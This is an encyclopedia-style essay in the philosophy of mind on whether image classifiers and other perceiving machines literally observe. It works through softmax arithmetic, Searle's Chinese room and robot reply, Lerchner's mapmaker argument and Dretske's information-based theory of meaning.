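# Whether a machine that processes observations can observe them: computation and perception in the philosophy of mind

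## What a machine classifier does and what is meant by perceiving

Machine perception is the branch of computer science concerned with systems that take in light, sound or other signals and produce information about their surroundings. Whether such systems literally perceive anything is a question in the philosophy of mind, disputed since engineers built the first pattern-recognising machines in the mid-twentieth century. Some philosophers hold that a machine only transforms signals, and that nobody observes anything until a person reads the result. Others hold that a machine perceives as literally as an animal does if its internal states play the right part in its behaviour. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "observe", which has several meanings. An image classifier, which assigns each image to one of a fixed set of categories, is a simple case for distinguishing them.

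### From light to the word "dog"

Suppose a camera films a warehouse yard at night while a guard sits indoors in front of a screen. An animal walks into the yard. Light bouncing off it passes through the lens and lands on a sensor, a grid of tiny light-sensitive cells. Each cell builds up an electric charge that grows with the light falling on it, and a circuit converts the charge into a whole number, commonly between 0 and 255. A colour picture 224 points high and 224 wide has one number each for red, green and blue at every point, or 150,528 numbers in all. *And Then the Hammer Broke* (Ye, 2024) points out that for a computer the image is only numbers arranged by height, width and colour, with no obvious grouping that marks out a dog.

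A neural network takes in these numbers. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by its own stored weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. The last layer has three units, one each for dog, cat and fox, and for this picture they produce the scores 4, 1 and 0. The scores have no fixed scale. To turn them into probabilities the program applies the softmax formula, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Here e⁴ is 54.60, e¹ is 2.72 and e⁰ is 1, which makes a total of 58.32:

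- dog: 54.60 / 58.32 ≈ 0.94
- cat: 2.72 / 58.32 ≈ 0.05
- fox: 1 / 58.32 ≈ 0.02

The exact probabilities add up to 1, though the rounded ones add up to slightly more. Only the differences between the scores matter, so 104, 101 and 100 would give the same probabilities. The formula also divides all of the probability among the listed categories. If a badger walks into the yard, the network can still only choose among dog, cat and fox, and it may well give one of them 0.94.

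The program then finds the largest probability, looks up the matching name in a list and sends the letters d, o, g to the screen. The guard reads them and goes to check the gate.

People enter this process at two points. One is training. Before anybody installed the camera, people chose the three categories and labelled thousands of pictures "dog", "cat" or "fox". The network began with random weights. For each training picture, a program compared the network's probabilities with the label and computed a penalty, usually the negative natural logarithm of the network's probability for the labelled category. With the probabilities above, the penalty is about 0.07 if the labeller wrote "dog" and about 4.1 if the labeller wrote "fox". The program shifted the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and went through the whole collection many times. The labellers therefore determined what counted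 as a right answer. If they had labelled every dog "fox", the same procedure would have produced a network that gives dogs a high fox score.

The classifier's arithmetic does not use the word "dog" that appears on the screen. If a programmer swapped "dog" and "cat" in the list of names, the same computation would produce "cat". The guard knows what the word means, and this is where the philosopher John Searle's argument about interpretation applies. But reading "dog" on a screen is much like getting a phone call about a dog in the yard. The guard has not seen the dog in either case, so either the machine saw it or nobody did.

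### Five things that "observe" can mean

Suppose now that the guard also looks out of the window. "Observe" can then stand for at least five things.

| Sense | What it involves | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Registering | Responding lawfully to a stimulus, with or without representing anything | A sensor cell gains charge in the light |
| Sorting | Assigning the stimulus to a category | The network gives its highest score to "dog" |
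| Perceiving | Taking in a thing in the world through the senses | The guard sees the dog through the window |
| Noticing that one perceives | Having one's own perceiving as the object of observation | The guard thinks: I can see it, but only just |
| Experiencing | Being in a state that it is like something to be in | The way the dog's pale coat looks to the guard under the lamp |

Nobody disputes that the camera registers light and that the network sorts pictures, but it is less clear whether either perceives anything. Registering light is not enough, since a curtain fades predictably in the sun without perceiving the sun. Sorting may not be enough either, since a vending machine sorts coins by weight and width and few people would say it sees them. One proposal is that perceiving also requires perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent a thing as the same while the signals at the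 senses change, as when the dog trots away and looks no smaller than before.

One can perceive something without noticing that one perceives it (second-order observation). A driver can see every bend of a familiar road without once considering that she is seeing it. It is much harder to say whether perceiving requires experience, and philosophers who agree about the driver disagree about this.

### Consciousness, function and implementation

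Philosophers call experience in this sense phenomenal consciousness. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) follow Thomas Nagel in defining a system as conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Their examples are the feeling of a scraped knee, the visual experience of colour and the taste of chocolate.

Functionalists define a mental state by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, whatever it is made of. For a functionalist, thirst is roughly the state that a lack of water causes and that leads a creature to the tap if it believes the tap works. Neurons fill that role in people, but the definition allows transistors to fill it too.

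Computational functionalists go further and hold that performing the right computations is enough for having a mind, or for being conscious. Campero and colleagues explain that "the right computations" can mean either the right pairing of inputs with outputs or the right method for getting from one to the other. Their example is two procedures for sorting a list. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, while merge sort combines short ordered lists into longer ones, but both produce the same final list. A functionalist about perception must also choose between these meanings, because two systems could answer "dog" to all the same pictures even if their intermediate states had little in common.

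Computational functionalism also differs from the belief that digital machines can be conscious. Campero and colleagues note that someone may accept that consciousness depends on computation but think the computation has to be analogue, in which case a digital machine would not be conscious.

Any such view needs an account of implementation, the relation between a physical system and a computation it carries out. Such accounts commonly start with a mapping from physical states to computational states. In a computer chip, for example, voltages near zero map to the digit 0 and voltages near one volt map to the digit 1. A circuit then implements the operation "not" if an input voltage in the range for 0 always leads to an output voltage in the range for 1, and an input in the range for 1 always leads to an output in the range for 0. More generally, a system implements a computation under a mapping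 f if, whenever the system is in a physical state p and the rules of the computation lead from f(p) to a state c, physical processes take the system from p to some state q for which f(q) = c. On this definition, the score of 4 in the warehouse computer is a pattern of voltages that the mapping pairs with the number 4.

Philosophers disagree about how freely one may choose the mapping. Campero and colleagues summarise Hilary Putnam and Searle as holding that which computation a system performs depends on the observer. David Chalmers and Gualtiero Piccinini reply that the system's causal structure or mechanisms determine which computation it performs.

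### Machines called perceivers, from 1958 to the present

People have called such machines perceivers for about as long as the machines have existed. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) described a hypothetical nervous system, or machine, and referred to its kind as a "perceiving system". It has a "retina" of sensory points, each either on or off. The points connect at random to association cells, and a cell fires when the excitation reaching it exceeds the inhibition by a set threshold. The association cells feed a small number of response units, which suppress one another until only one remains active. In training, an experimenter shows the machine a series of patterns and "forces" the desired response to each. The association cells active at that moment gain strength, so they contribute more to the same response next time. The experimenter has the same role as the labellers of the dog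 classifier, and one of Rosenblatt's examples of a response is "dog" or "not dog".

Rosenblatt's mathematics dealt largely with whether the machine could respond correctly to new patterns. He calculated that it would do no better than chance on random scatters of dots in arbitrary groups. It can do better on patterns that fall into real classes, such as squares and circles, but only if a cell that responds to one square is more likely than cells in general to respond to another square, and less likely than cells in general to respond to a circle. Given enough training, the machine then does as well on new squares as on old ones, and with enough association cells its errors become negligible. Simulations of one version on an IBM 704 computer confirmed the main predictions. A physical machine followed. Lehigh University's exhibit on *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt's 1962 book, describes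 an optical device that identified the images put in front of it.

Rosenblatt's perceptron sorted its inputs. He defined a response as any distinguishable state of the organism, and he did not ask what perceiving a square might involve beyond responding correctly to squares. He was concerned about the perceptron's difficulty with relations between two things. It could learn to name the colour of a shape on the left, but "Name the object left of the square" was generally too difficult for it.

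Others hesitated to say that machines perceive. *Scientific American* introduced Selfridge's *Pattern Recognition by Machine* (1960) with the remark that computers can doubtless think "but they still cannot perceive". *Notes on the distinction between character recognition machines and perceiving machines* (Jones and Taube, 1961) held that a character recognition machine passively puts its inputs into categories fixed in advance, while a perceiving machine develops its own scheme. The dog classifier fails that test because people supplied its three categories. One variant of the perceptron might pass it. Rosenblatt reported that if the strength of the cells decays in proportion to its size, and every response is reinforced whether right or wrong, the machine comes to respond differently to two classes of patterns without anyone telling it which is which.

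The origin of the categories does not seem to determine whether something perceives, though. A bank's computer can group customers by their spending without being given any labels, but few people would say that it perceives them. A child who learns the word "fox" from a parent still sees foxes.

Kenneth Sayre, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame who had earlier worked as a systems analyst at MIT, drew a different distinction, between classifying and recognising. As Duin and Pękalska report his view in *The Science of Pattern Recognition*, classifying is a task that one can carry out with some success, whereas recognising either happens or does not. A clerk can be told to classify letters and spend a morning doing it badly, but someone trying to recognise a friend's face can only look harder, not spend a morning recognising it. According to P. M.'s review of his book *Recognition*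 (1965), Sayre traced engineers' trouble in building machines to read handwriting to a confusion of classification with recognition. Joined-up writing does pose a special problem for a classifier, which engineers call Sayre's paradox. The classifier has to locate the end of each letter before it can classify the letter, but often the end becomes clear only once one has recognised the word.

The dog classifier clearly classifies, since it gives an answer for every picture and engineers grade it by the share it gets right. But this does not show that it never recognises anything. One could say that it recognises a dog whenever it classifies one correctly and for the right reasons. Whether it recognises dogs then depends on what the right reasons are. Duin and Pękalska associate recognition with unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for groupings in unlabelled data, and classification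 with learning from labels. The match seems loose, because one can also run a grouping program on command, with better or worse results. On their account, a person is still needed at the end, because a scientist has to confirm that the grouping is a real pattern.

The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster divided machines in another way, into trivial and non-trivial ones, and Zylinska takes up this distinction in *Beyond Machine Vision*. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input, while a non-trivial machine's output also depends on an internal state that earlier inputs have changed. A classifier whose weights no longer change is trivial in this sense.

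Researchers at first wrote rules by hand for picking out telling features of an image, but dogs, or houses, vary too much for such rules to work. Ye, following the computer-vision researchers Fei-Fei Li and Ranjay Krishna, describes how the field turned instead to large, diverse and accurately labelled collections of pictures. Ye thinks this changed the division of labour between people and machines. A telescope supplies features and an astronomer turns them into knowledge, whereas a present-day network does both jobs and people accept, check or reject the output. That describes the guard's situation well. But Ye uses "perception" to mean the mapping of an object to a set of salient features, and by that definition any machine that extracts features from a picture perceives. Ye offers no argument there against the view that perceiving takes more.

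Models are no longer limited to a short list of categories. A typical one cuts a picture into small patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and feeds these, together with the user's words, into a language model. The language model computes a softmax over many thousands of words and pieces of words, selects one, adds it to the input and repeats. The guard may now read that a brown dog is limping towards the open gate, instead of just "dog", and can ask what stands to the left of the gate, the kind of question the perceptron could not answer. People still write the captions used in training and read the output. However, one easy reason for denying that the machine perceives, that it can only choose among three words, no longer applies.

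### Two questions

A model that takes its own words as input is processing its own outputs. Rosenblatt had already described something similar when he wrote that a perceptron could learn to produce ordered sequences of responses if its responses were fed back through its sensory channels. But a machine can process its own output without treating it as its own, or as the result of an observation. If someone turns the warehouse camera to face the screen, the network receives a picture of the word "dog" and assigns probabilities as it would for any other picture. A guard who notices that she can see the dog, by contrast, is observing her own seeing.

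Perceiving is also different from observing one's own perceiving. A frog may see a fly and never notice that it sees one, and a machine might keep an accurate record of its own classifications although none of them was a perception. Whether processing an input can be perceiving is therefore a separate question from whether processing one's own outputs can be observing one's own observations.

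## The view that a machine's output becomes an observation only when a person reads it

People who deny that the warehouse classifier observes anything often point to the guard. The machine lights up some dots on a screen, and it takes someone who can read English to get from the dots to a dog. In steps, the argument is as follows:

1. The classifier's output is a physical state, such as a set of voltages in a chip or a pattern of lit dots on a screen.
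2. That state means "dog" only under an interpretation.
3. A person supplies the interpretation.
4. When a person sees a dog, nobody outside her has to interpret the state of her brain to make it a sight of a dog.
5. Therefore the machine does not perceive the dog.

The conclusion does not quite follow from steps 1 to 4, which only describe a difference between the machine and the guard. The argument also needs the premise that perceiving requires a state with intrinsic meaning, one that is about something without anybody giving it that meaning. The word on the screen has only derived meaning, like any printed word.

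Step 2 is easy to accept for the word "dog", which means nothing to someone who knows no English. But the score inside the network goes up when light from a dog reaches the camera, whatever anyone calls the animal, so the step is harder to accept there. If the argument covered only the word, it would show that the machine does not understand English, but not whether it sees. Its defenders therefore have to show that the score needs an interpreter too. Some critics reply that a machine's causal structure determines what it computes. Others attack step 4 and ask who interprets the outputs of the brain.

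### Readers and designers

The argument changes depending on whether the person in step 3 is the guard who reads the screen or one of the people who built the classifier and labelled its training pictures.

Suppose an engineer has connected the program to the gate so that the gate locks whenever the probability for "dog" passes 0.9. At three in the morning, while the guard is asleep, a dog walks in, the gate locks and the program adds a line to its log. The guard reads the log at seven. If meaning comes from readers, the line meant nothing until then, but if it comes from designers, the line meant "dog" from the start, because people had already chosen and named the categories. The meaning is still derived in the second case, but it does not depend on anyone reading the log.

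The version about readers fits one way scientists talk. If an Arctic weather station stores temperatures that nobody ever looks at, one might well say that nobody has observed the temperature there. But reading the log at seven, like getting a phone call about the dog, only gives the guard knowledge and does not turn the output into anybody's perception.

The version about designers has a different weakness. A child learns the word "fox" from a parent, but the child's thoughts about foxes still have meaning of their own. So the fact that people gave a system its categories does not show that its states have no meaning of their own. Something else has to explain why the child's thought is about foxes and the classifier's state is not.

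Most statements of the argument draw on the work of the philosopher John Searle, who did not separate its two versions. Searle (1980) wrote in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that any intentionality computers seem to have is in the minds of the people who program them and the people who use them. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the property of being about something, as a belief can be about rain.

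### The Chinese room and the robot's camera

In 1980 Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although the story does not include that detail.

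Searle imagines that he is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching symbols in one batch to symbols in another by shape alone and for choosing which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, they call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he passes back answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he does not understand a word. He has everything a computer gets from running the program, so he concludes that the computer does not understand either.

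The best-known objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know that any of the symbols refers to hamburgers. Searle also rejects the suggestion that a subsystem in the man understands Chinese without his knowing it. He says the only ground for believing this is that the right answers come out, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. He adds that one can also describe his stomach as taking in and putting out information, and nobody thinks that it understands anything.

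For perception, the important objection is the robot reply. Its supporters say that if the computer were put inside a robot with a television camera to see with and arms and legs to act with, the robot would really understand. Searle first points out that this concedes that understanding takes causal relations with the world as well as symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot, in the computer's place. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out drive the motors, but he does not know this. He follows the same rules as before, and he does not see what is in front of the camera, because it gives him only more symbols.

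The same is true of the warehouse classifier. A clerk could do the network's arithmetic by hand and write down which of three boxes got the highest total. She would never learn that there had been a dog, or even that the numbers came from a picture.

This shows that the clerk does not see the yard, but the robot or the classifier still might, because a part of something that sees need not see anything itself. Searle extends his conclusion to the whole robot by referring back to his answer about memorising, but that answer works less well here. A man can memorise a rule book and so contain the whole Chinese room, but he cannot memorise a camera that is receiving light from a dog. The camera and the yard, which are what the robot reply added, stay outside him.

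Searle accepts behaviour as some evidence of mental states. If a robot behaved just like a person, he says, it would be reasonable to credit it with mental states until we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. We do not expect to learn this about dogs and monkeys. We cannot make sense of their behaviour without crediting them with mental states, and we can see that they have eyes and skin much like our own. Searle takes the everyday remark that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature as a metaphor. Tools serve our purposes, so we naturally talk as if they shared our states of mind.

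He also doesn't think that only living things could perceive. In his view, brains are machines that produce perception and understanding through their physical and chemical structure, and Martians made of different stuff might have minds too. He compares this to whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis, a question only investigation can settle. But he denies that running a program is enough to produce perception or understanding, whatever the program runs on.

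### Whether a chip contains symbols at all

In his Chinese room argument, Searle assumed that a computer manipulates symbols and denied only that it understands them. Ten years later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he gave up that assumption and argued that a thing's physical properties alone don't make it a symbol. He developed the point in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992).

Searle starts from Alan Turing's definition of computation, on which a machine reads, writes and erases 0s and 1s according to rules. A physical computer contains only voltages that people treat as 0s and 1s, and water pipes or trained pigeons could be used instead. Searle contrasts this with carburettors. A carburettor can be brass or steel, but it has to produce a certain physical effect, so it can't be made out of pigeons. Hearts likewise pump blood whatever anybody thinks of them, but syntax, the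 formal arrangement of symbols, is observer-relative. It exists only where someone treats physical states as symbols.

Searle said that, under the textbook definition, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the program's structure. He thought a stricter definition, such as one requiring the right causal relations between states, could probably rule out the wall, but that the main difficulty would remain. Nature might produce objects shaped like chairs, but they would function as chairs only for someone who used them that way, and he held that the same is true of computations.

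Searle argued in 1980 that the arrangement of symbols does not give them meaning, and in 1990 that the physical properties of a state do not make it a symbol, so one argument can fail without the other. If the second argument is right, the chip contains only voltages, and the score of 4 is part of the engineer's description of it. Even the modest statement that the classifier "only processes numbers" would then overstate what is in the chip.

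Searle applies this to seeing with the example of a car coming towards him. A computational model of vision takes in the pattern of light on the retina and ends by printing the sentence "There is a car coming toward me". In his brain, light sets off electrical and chemical reactions that end in a visual experience, which he calls an event as concrete as a hurricane. He thinks people overlook the difference because the same sentence can report both the model's output and the experience. David Marr's theory of vision describes how the brain gets from a flat image on the retina to a three-dimensional description of the scene, and Searle asks who is supposed to read that description. With an ordinary shop-bought computer, the user reads the output.

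The example makes step 4 vivid, but the comparison is a little unfair, because printing a sentence is an optional last stage that the program locking the gate doesn't need. It would be better to compare the states inside the program that lead it to lock the gate with the brain states that lead someone to jump out of the car's way. Searle would answer that only the brain states produce an experience. But then his argument depends on experience, and someone who thinks that perceiving can happen without experience has no reason to accept it.

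### Computing by assignment

Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, defends a milder version of the claim about syntax. He agrees with Searle that computation is not intrinsic to a machine, but he thinks "observer-relative" is the wrong term because whether an electronic device is computing does not depend on whether anyone is observing it, just as a chair that is never used is still a chair. He also denies that every intrinsic property belongs to physics. A heart really is a pump, though "pump" is not a term of physics, and birds flew south in V-shaped flocks long before anyone existed to notice the shape.

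According to Preston, a computer does depend on something a person once did. Someone who designed it must have matched one kind of electronic state to 0 and another kind to 1. The choice is arbitrary in that high voltage could as well have stood for 0, though not just any state of any circuit would serve. Once someone has made the assignment, it is an objective matter whether the device is a computer and what it computes. Preston compares this to money. A piece of paper is a banknote because a central bank gave such paper that status, and it remains one when nobody is looking. He concludes that computers literally compute, but that no natural scientist could have discovered this by studying their physics.

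If Preston is right, the classifier computes the same thing whether or not the guard is asleep, because what it computes depends on its designers. But his claim is about computation, and extending it to perception takes a further argument. A guide dog has her job because people trained her and gave it to her, yet she sees the kerb without anyone having assigned a meaning to her states. So something can have an ability that people did not confer, even if they conferred its status. To show that the classifier has no such ability, one would need a reason to think that there is nothing to its states beyond what people assigned.

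### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tries to supply that reason in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), which gives his own views and not the company's. The paper was downloaded 28,304 times within six weeks, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026). Lerchner argues against computational functionalism about consciousness, and he thinks one can refute it without a theory of consciousness, by looking closely at what computation is.

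Lerchner starts from the usual account of implementation, on which a mapping f pairs physical states with computational ones, and asks where the mapping comes from. A transistor settles at about 5 volts and stays there, a physical fact that he calls discretization. He distinguishes this from alphabetization, which is counting every voltage in a certain range as the same symbol, say "1". Physics provides the stable states, but someone has to decide which voltages count as the same symbol. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts, for example, is a real physical event, but it makes no difference to the computation because someone has assigned both voltages the same symbol.

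In Lerchner's view, somebody has to attach physical tokens to concepts, and he calls this somebody the mapmaker. He avoids the word "observer" because it suggests a person who merely looks on. The mapmaker first forms concepts by picking out what is common to many experiences, as one gets the concept of red from seeing red things, and then attaches tokens to them. Lerchner denies that a program can form concepts this way. A program that groups unlabelled pictures may find a cluster of red ones, but in his view the cluster is only a location in a space of numbers, since nothing in the program has experienced red. He says the mapmaker is the whole living organism, not a little man in the brain who reads its signals.

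To show that physics does not determine the alphabet, Lerchner imagines a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Suppose they are 1, 3, 2 and 4 volts. If 1 stands for the note C, 2 for D, 3 for E and 4 for F, the device plays C, E, D, F. Under another mapping, the same voltages are share prices of £10, £30, £20 and £40. If 1 stands for F, 2 for E, 3 for D and 4 for C, the device plays the first tune backwards. Nothing about the voltages favours one mapping over the others, so Lerchner concludes that a mapmaker has to choose.

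He then argues that physics gives rise to conscious organisms, which must form concepts before they can set up a computation. He concludes that functionalists who expect computation to produce consciousness have the order backwards, because there would be no computation without a conscious mapmaker.

This last step is open to doubt. Even if it takes a conscious person to describe a chip as computing, the chip's physical activity goes on without the description, just as a volcano erupts whether or not anyone has mapped it. The argument from order leaves open whether that activity could involve experience. Lerchner argues separately that what the symbols mean has no effect on what the machine does, because a logic gate switches when a voltage crosses a threshold and would switch in the same way if the symbol referred to nothing. A functionalist could accept this and reply that what matters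 is how the voltages affect one another, which brings back the dispute about causal structure.

Lerchner's treatment of robots closely follows Searle's. He describes three stages. Sensors turn light or heat into a smoothly varying voltage, which a converter that people have calibrated turns into whole numbers. A program then works on the numbers, and motors turn the results into movement. The program operates only at the middle stage, on numbers whose meaning people have fixed. Lerchner argues that the sensors and motors cannot turn this work into experience, any more than live instruments can turn a weather model into the atmosphere. He calls the belief that they can the transduction fallacy.

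Some recent robots learn to turn sensor readings directly into motor commands, with no human-readable symbols in between. Lerchner replies that their chips still work on floating-point numbers, a format that people designed. He thinks analogue chips would also depend on people, because someone has to pick out a certain charge as the result, much as the hands of a clock show three o'clock only to people who can tell the time.

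Lerchner concedes to the robot's defenders that sensors and motors solve part of the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols can connect to things in the world instead of only to other symbols. This concession may do little to weaken an argument about consciousness, but it does much more to weaken one against machine perception. The device with the four voltages could stand for a tune or for share prices because nothing outside it helped determine which. The classifier's dog score, by contrast, goes up when there is a dog in front of the camera, whatever key is used to interpret it. If such a connection is enough to make the score about dogs, step 2 of the argument fails for the score even if it holds for the word. Lerchner would say that the score still lacks any meaning that the machine experiences. His argument therefore counts against machine perception only if perceiving requires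 experience.

He takes a similar view of machines that process their own outputs. He accepts that networks feeding their results back into themselves can reproduce the structure of introspection, but he denies that this gives their states meaning. Likewise, a second program that reads the word "dog" in the log is not a reader in the sense that step 3 requires, since somebody would have to interpret its states in turn. For the same reason, on this view, a machine observes neither the dog nor its own observations.

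Like Searle, Lerchner allows that engineers might one day build a conscious artefact. He does not hold that consciousness must be biological, but he thinks such an artefact would be conscious because of its physical make-up, whatever program it ran.

### Older versions, and an appeal to metabolism

In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) trace the idea to Alfred Korzybski's 1933 remark that a map is not the territory, and they find the transduction fallacy already in Searle's answer to the robot reply. Luciano Floridi's work on levels of abstraction is another forerunner, though he was concerned with how to describe complex systems and stayed largely neutral about what they are.

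One of two precedents of theirs that add to the argument is an electronic gate from a 2013 paper by Spencer and colleagues, including Bishop and Nasuto. The gate outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. An engineer who takes 5 volts as "true" will say it computes "and", because the output is true only if both inputs are. An engineer who takes 0 volts as "true" will say it computes "or", because the output is true if at least one input is. This is a stronger case than Searle's wall because both engineers' readings of a real component are simple and natural. Still, a lamp controlled by the gate comes on in the same circumstances whichever engineer is right.

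The other comes from Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, who in 1986 described programs that treated the contents of a computer's memory as positions on a screen. Regular figures appeared, some with circles in them, although nobody had designed the programs to draw circles. A viewer supplied the description "drawing a circle" afterwards, which is awkward for anyone who thinks designers settle what a program is doing.

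Bishop and Nasuto also extend the argument to a newer theory, which holds that computation is a real feature of certain physical mechanisms and needs no interpreter. They answer that someone still has to decide where the mechanism begins and ends and which of its states count as the same. The neuroscientist Ryota Kanai makes a related objection to Lerchner, that a map needs a mapmaker but a mechanism does not. Bishop and Nasuto reply that "the right kind of mechanism" is itself an abstract type, and that someone has to say which systems belong to it. This reply seems to count equally against their own proposal that consciousness depends on metabolism, the process by which an organism keeps producing and repairing its own parts, because "metabolism" is an abstract type too.

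Bishop and Nasuto propose this because an organism has something at stake. Hunger matters to an animal because it will die if it does not eat, and nobody has to assign hunger that importance. Nothing matters in this way to what they call a tin-can robot, which engineers assemble from sensors, motors and a controller. In support they cite a robot that Nasuto and colleagues built, in which a culture of living rat neurons received signals from the sensors and sent commands to the wheels through a grid of electrodes. The robot showed no sign of agency or understanding. Bishop and Nasuto infer that living tissue is not enough without the metabolism of a whole organism. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because a dish of neurons also lacks the size and structure of a rat's brain, which might explain the result instead.

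Bishop and Nasuto also discuss the philosopher Ron Chrisley's point that even if computation is not enough for consciousness, it may be a necessary part of something that is. A fast car does not win a race without a good driver, but it may still be part of what wins. Bishop and Nasuto reply that in such a case the physical processes alone would produce the consciousness, and calling some of them computations would add nothing. However, they accept that an artificial system with the right self-maintaining organisation could be conscious, so they do not rule out an artefact one day seeing a dog.

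## The functionalist view that a machine perceives if its states play the right role

Functionalists think the classifier's dog score can be about a dog without anyone interpreting it. On their view, what the score is about depends on what makes it rise and what it then causes. When a dog raises the score at three in the morning and the score makes the gate lock, the machine has responded to the dog, and it doesn't matter that the guard is asleep. Functionalists disagree about how much more a state's role must include for the machine to perceive. If it includes too little, even a thermostat perceives the temperature of the room, and many people would take that as a reason to reject the view.

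### Carrying information about a cause

The philosopher Fred Dretske started from the information that a state carries. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he says a state carries the information that there is a dog in the yard if the probability of a dog, given that state, is 1, and would be lower without it. If a lamp on the guard's desk lights only when a dog is in the yard, the probability of a dog, given that the lamp is on, is 1, so the lamp carries that information even if nobody looks at it. If a fox causes one lighting in twenty, the probability falls to 0.95, and the lamp carries only the information that there is a dog or a fox. These probabilities depend on what actually turns the lamp on, and are different from the 0.94 that the network computes for a single picture.

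This definition connects a machine's states to the world without a reader, but it also implies that a state can never be wrong. The lamp indicates only that there is a dog or a fox, so it is right even when a fox turns it on and we want to say that it wrongly indicated a dog. Dretske came to think this was a serious fault. In a passage from 1988 that Egan quotes in *How to Think about Mental Content*, he writes that when a system gets things right, it has "something approximating meaning" only if it can also get them wrong.

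A further difficulty is explaining which of its causes a perceptual state is about. Dilworth (2006) explains in *A reflexive dispositional analysis of mechanistic perception* that when someone looks at a red surface, the signals in her optic nerve vary with the colour of the surface, but just as regularly with the light on her retina. The correlation therefore does not explain why she sees the surface and not the light.

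Dretske's solution was to add function. A state represents a dog if its function is to carry the information that a dog is there, and it misrepresents when it fails to do this, as a fuel gauge does when it sticks at "full". By 1995 Dretske was deriving the functions of the senses from evolution, but, as Dilworth points out, this doesn't help with machines. A fuel gauge gets its function from engineers, which brings back the worry that a machine's states mean what they do only because of us.

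Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, accepts that people's purposes settle what counts as an error for a machine, but he doesn't think this is a problem. His example is the coin tester in an American drinks machine. A quarter puts the tester into a certain state, and it accepts the coin. Sometimes a worthless metal disc puts it into the same state, and we call that a mistake. If someone ships the device to Panama, where some quarter-balboa coins have the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as a US quarter, accepting a US quarter becomes the mistake. Nothing inside the device has changed, only what its owners want it for. Searle and Dretske would agree about the coin tester, but they think there is a deeper fact about what a person's state means. Dennett denies this. If he is right, the classifier's dependence on people's purposes for what counts as an error doesn't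 set it apart from us in the way Searle supposed.

### Why Dretske denied that computers had minds

In *Machines and the mental*, Dretske (1985) argued that even the most sophisticated computers of the time had no mental states, though one might expect otherwise from his theory of information. He accepted that they pick up, process and transmit information, but objected that what their symbols mean makes no difference to what they do.

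Dretske's example was a dog that police have trained to find marijuana in luggage. The smell produces a state in the dog's nervous system that occurs only when marijuana is near, so in Dretske's sense the state means that marijuana is near. The state makes the dog wag its tail, and an officer who sees this comes to believe there is marijuana in the suitcase. Dretske thought the dog has no such belief, because the state causes the wagging but what the state means does not explain it. When a person smells marijuana and wags a finger to signal it, what her state means does explain what she does. A typical program of 1985 was like the dog in this respect. It handled the symbol for "dog" by rules that a programmer had written, and it would have handled the symbol in the same way if it had stood for cats. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) argued that symbols are information only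 if they matter to the thing that manipulates them.

Dretske argued that a meaning can cause things, though this may seem odd. He compared it to the difference in weight between a basketball and a bowling ball, which tips a pair of scales even though it is a relation and not a thing. He also gave the example of a doorbell, whose sound means that someone is at the door because the two have occurred together. When a person has experienced them together, that experience changes what the sound makes her do.

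Beckermann, in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* (roughly, "Understanding meaning as the mark of the mental"), replies that by this standard people don't respond to meanings either. If a sign's meaning were enough to make someone shout "Fire!", she would shout it on reading news of a fire in any language, including those she does not know. If the meaning works only together with a familiar sign, she should stop responding once the sign loses that meaning. Beckermann imagines a dog, Hasso, whose owner rings a bell whenever there is a full bowl in the kitchen. One day the owner decides to ring it only when it is raining. The bell now means rain, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen. Beckermann concludes that dogs and people both act on the meaning they have learned to connect with a sign, even if the sign no longer has that meaning.

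Dretske could answer that the old connection between bell and food still explains why Hasso runs, because it explains how he came to run at that sound. His later theory says much the same. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out its three conditions:

1. Internal states of some type R correlate with a feature E of the environment.
2. The system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in an R state.
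3. It learns this partly because R states correlate with E.

Suppose a bird pecks at red pellets and likes the taste. A state of its visual system that correlates with red pellets comes to control its pecking because of that correlation. From then on, according to Dretske, the state represents red pellets, and we can say the bird believes that a red pellet is there.

But the sniffer dog also learned its response, and its trainers rewarded that response because it correlated with marijuana. The dog seems to meet the conditions, and Butlin argues that image classifiers do too. His example is AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity in it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training preserves the link from that pattern to the output "panda" because of this correlation. The same is true of the warehouse classifier and dogs. In 1993 Dretske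 wrote that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, since nothing artificial is a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske had already discussed learning in artificial networks. The claim is hard to defend now that engineers design the training procedure and let it set the weights. Dretske's remarks about the computers of 1985 therefore give no good reason to deny that a trained network has meaningful states.

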